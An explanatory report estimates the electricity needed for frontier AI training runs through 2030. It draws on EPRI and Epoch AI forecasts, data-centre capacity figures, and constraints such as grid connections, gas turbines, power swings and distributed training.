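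To stay on trend, a model released a year after Grok 4 would need about 900 GWh to train. The available data centres make this possible. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to its *AI energy use*. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, close to the historical growth in training power.

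A single run's energy use is hard to estimate from a site's capacity, though. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company was training a model at its first site in Abilene, Texas. The website LifeArchitect.ai quotes him in *GPT 6* and guesses that he meant GPT-6. About 0.3 GW was operating there in April. Using all of it for 100 days at a load factor of 75% would take 540 GWh, more than Grok 4's training used but below the trend. Altman did not say how much of the site the run used, how long it would last or whether other sites contributed.

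Grok 5's training energy is just as hard to estimate. xAI's Colossus 2 site had at least 830 MW of server power in June 2026, according to Epoch AI. But Elon Musk said in April that the site was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reported in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). Colossus 2 also supplies computing to Anthropic. Musk has not said which of the models will become Grok 5, and parameter counts alone aren't enough to calculate training compute.

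## How much electricity would a gigawatt-scale run use, and can it be supplied?

A training run that peaks at 1 GW and lasts 100 days, with a load factor of 75%, uses 1.8 terawatt-hours (TWh):

1 GW × 2,400 hours × 0.75 = 1,800 GWh = 1.8 TWh

That is about six times the estimate for Grok 4, or a year's electricity for roughly 170,000 American households.

The result depends on what the gigawatt covers. EPRI gives peak power for the whole data centre, including cooling, so multiplying its figures by PUE would count the overhead twice. Epoch AI's figures for individual sites cover only IT power, the power available to the computing equipment. If the 1 GW were IT power and the PUE were 1.2, the same run would use about 2.2 TWh.

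### The forecast for 2028 and 2030

In their August 2025 white paper, EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs would draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. They drew random values for three growth rates:

- Training compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9).
- Hardware efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year. The upper figure assumes that a switch to 8-bit arithmetic doubles efficiency over five years.
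- Training runs get 10% to 20% longer each year.

For each draw, they divided compute growth by the other two. In the median result, power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.2 and 2.9.

The range for 2030 matches a starting point of 80 MW at the beginning of 2025, the value on EPRI's fitted trend. Five years of growth from there gives 4 GW at 2.2 times a year, about 9.5 GW at the median rate, and 16 GW at 2.9 times a year. EPRI's main text instead mentions a starting point of around 100 MW, which would raise the range to roughly 5 to 20 GW.

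A simpler forecast in the white paper continues the growth of 2.2 times a year seen since 2018 and reaches around 4 GW, the bottom of the range. The main forecast is higher because it assumes that run lengths will grow more slowly and that developers will add chips faster to compensate, though Epoch AI acknowledges that compute growth might slow instead. Growth at the rate of leading AI supercomputers, 1.95 times a year, would give only about 2.3 GW by 2030.

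EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply this much power, and it says 10 GW runs may not be feasible by 2030. Anthropic expected faster growth, predicting in 2025 that frontier runs would need linked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027.

### The forecast in terawatt-hours

If training runs last 100 days in 2025 and get 15% longer each year, they will last about 150 days in 2028 and 200 days in 2030. The table applies a 75% load factor to EPRI's forecasts.

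| Run | Peak power | Length | Energy | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, low | 1 GW | 150 days | 2.7 TWh | 9 |
| 2028, high | 2 GW | 150 days | 5.4 TWh | 17 |
| 2030, low | 4 GW | 200 days | 14.4 TWh | 46 |
| 2030, high | 16 GW | 200 days | 57.6 TWh | 186 |

If training energy kept growing at its historical rate of 2.9 times a year from Grok 4, a frontier run at the start of 2030 would use about 37 TWh, near the middle of the range for that year.

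In November 2026, the IEA projected that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly double their use in 2025. A single run would use 1.4% of the 2030 total at the low end of the forecast and 5.8% at the high end. While it lasted, the 16 GW run would draw an average of 12 GW, about a tenth of the average for all data centres.

Estimates of AI's total power have risen since the white paper. EPRI assumed about 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025 and thought it could exceed 100 GW by 2030. Epoch AI later put the total at about 30 GW by the last quarter of 2025. Ostrovsky writes that the United States alone could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. At 70% average use, 100 GW would take about 610 TWh a year. That would leave less than 400 TWh of the IEA's projected total for AI in other countries and all other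 computing worldwide. Data centres of all kinds used more than that in 2025, so the trend is hard to reconcile with the IEA's projection.

### What the largest sites can draw

The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, which is close to the growth rate in the forecast, but Epoch AI fitted that trend to just six records since mid-2024, which rose from 237 MW to 946 MW of IT power. Of the five future records it identified, the two expected by early 2027 roughly follow the trend, but the three expected in 2028 are at about half the trend's level.

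Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, because the sample is small and the dates and power figures are uncertain. The list of future sites may also be incomplete. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, developers have taken the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, so construction might not have started yet on a record-setting site for late 2028.

Epoch AI's latest figures put two sites above 1 GW of IT power. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, owns the larger one.

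| Site | Users | Working IT power | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 824 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 369 MW (July 2026) | 2,263 MW (2028) |

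Epoch AI expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle.

The evidence for Abilene is unusually good. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a total of 618 MW. Epoch AI estimated from the pace of construction that the other two would be operating by November. For New Carlisle's two newest buildings, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on a rule of thumb for how long a building takes to start operating after its roof is finished.

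EPRI's forecast is for whole-facility power, so these sites' IT power has to be converted before comparing them. Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and Google and by 1.4 for others, which gives about 1.2 GW for New Carlisle, 1.15 GW for Abilene and 1.7 GW for Colossus 2. All three could therefore power a 1 GW run more than a year before 2028, if a developer used enough of the site for it.

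### Announced and working capacity

A site's working capacity can lag far behind its headline figure, as it did at Colossus 2. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* lists the site with a target of 1 GW for mid-2026, but with only 350 to 400 MW working and enough cooling for about 350 MW, according to satellite estimates. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts its IT power at 239 MW in January 2026, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. The site therefore came close to its target on time, but the 1 GW figure was about four times its IT power in January.

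Capacity estimates from satellite images are also uncertain. Analysts can count the cooling units on a site, but the heat those units remove depends on their fan speed, and Epoch AI warns that the true capacity could be half or twice its model's estimate. Where other evidence was available, the model's estimates were within a factor of 1.5. Companies also define "operational" differently, with some using it once a site starts drawing power and others only when its computing clusters come online.

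Microsoft (2026) announced in June that the first facility on its Wisconsin campus was "fully operational" and housed the world's most powerful supercomputer. A month later, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimated that the campus had 369 MW of IT power, about 16% of what it expects there in 2028. Microsoft may have meant the most powerful single connected system, since Colossus 2 had more than twice as much total computing capacity.

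Construction forecasts have a mixed record. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, and Epoch AI now estimates 1.475 million. The article also forecast that Fairwater Wisconsin would be complete by September 2027, but Epoch AI has since moved that date to the second quarter of 2028.

Plans that have not reached construction deserve more scepticism. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects companies to build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned power, so it concludes that operators will use 25% of the planned power. That seems slightly too low, because sites that fall short of their plans will still use some power. The estimate does not apply directly to the sites in the table, because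 Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started.

### Has anyone carried out a gigawatt run?

No one has publicly documented a gigawatt training run. As of August 2026, the largest run in Poleg's chart was still just over 100 MW. A larger one may already have happened or be under way, because developers rarely announce when training starts and often release the model months later.

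A gigawatt site may not supply a gigawatt to a single training run. One site can serve several companies and runs at once, as Colossus 2 does. Epoch AI also counts nearby buildings as one data centre even if no network connects them, so one run may not be able to use them all. The average power use of large AI sites is typically 60% to 80% of their capacity.

Companies have reasons to build more capacity than a single training run needs. According to EPRI, Amazon designed its Indiana campus to support a single enormous run, but may use it for smaller models or inference if runs that large prove unnecessary. The chips are too expensive to leave idle between runs.

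If Anthropic used all of New Carlisle for one 100-day run at a 75% load factor, the run would use about 2.2 TWh. A run on a quarter of the site would use 0.56 TWh, still more than the estimate for Grok 4.

### What could limit the supply

The largest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 GW. Ostrovsky expects that frontier training could need 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, so even that plant could not power such a run alone.

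Connecting a site to the grid is a more immediate problem. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, an article on the construction boom, reports that new transmission lines take about a decade and that the backlog for gas turbines stretches into the early 2030s. It also reports that the utility AEP Ohio had to pause all new data centre connections. The IEA's November outlook also lists delays in grid connections, along with shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment.

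Epoch AI's estimates for the largest sites work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, mostly for hardware. If a facility draws 1.3 times its IT power, sites for a 4 GW run would cost about $117 billion and sites for a 16 GW run about $470 billion. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would need savings or outside finance to keep expanding at the same rate. But in an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

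Local opposition can also stop a project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a ban on future data centres in Lordstown, Ohio, and resistance to a site in Michigan. It also notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. That capacity may still be built for Microsoft, which Epoch AI lists as the owner and user of an Abilene expansion planned for 2027.

### Gas turbines and flexible demand

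Developers have avoided some of the wait for grid connections by generating their own electricity. The original Colossus site opened in mid-2024 with a grid connection of only 8 MW and about a dozen gas turbines, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*. For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. In Ohio, Meta won approval for a 400 MW gas plant beside its Prometheus data centre and then raised the planned capacity to 700 MW.

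On-site turbines supply power quickly for a company that already has them, but the backlog of turbine orders makes this approach harder to repeat. The turbines also cause local pollution. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near the first Colossus site after xAI installed turbines there.

Another approach is to use less electricity when the grid is busiest. Grids have to meet demand on the hottest or coldest days, so much of their capacity is spare for the rest of the year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could free up 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%. A site running constantly uses 0.25% of its annual electricity in about 22 hours.

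Training is harder to adjust in this way than inference. A company can send users' requests to a data centre in another region when the local grid is under strain. A training run normally needs all its chips working together, so slowing some can hold up the rest.

### Why training makes power use swing

The same coordination makes a training run's power demand uneven. Each chip processes its share of the data, and then the chips exchange results so they can all update the model in the same way. They draw less power while they wait for the exchange to finish, then all resume calculating at nearly the same moment. In inference, requests arrive at different times, so the fluctuations in individual chips' power use tend to cancel out.

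The IEA describes power demand swinging by more than 50% within a second, which would amount to over 500 MW at a 1 GW site. The grid or the site's own generators would have to handle these swings repeatedly. Batteries can absorb some of the variation, and satellite images show a battery facility at Colossus 2.

### Training across several sites

In distributed training, a developer links several data centres and trains one model across them. Google trained Gemini this way across data centres in separate metropolitan areas, and has reportedly linked sites 15 to 50 miles apart. Each site does part of the training, and the sites regularly exchange updates to keep their copies of the model consistent. Longer distances require more fibre-optic cable and delay these exchanges, so chips may spend more time waiting.

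Reinforcement learning may be easier to distribute, because sites can generate many of the model's attempts separately and send back the results. EPRI suggests that this stage's different hardware needs could help make distributed training practical.

In October 2025, Epoch AI published a design for a 10 GW training run across about a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. No single grid connection or power plant would have to supply the whole run. If the load were split evenly, each site would need a little over 800 MW, which is less than Colossus 2, New Carlisle or Abilene can already draw.

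Distributed training does not reduce the total electricity or the number of chips needed, and may increase both if chips wait longer for data. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they turn to distributed training, and the sites planned for 2028 fit that expectation.
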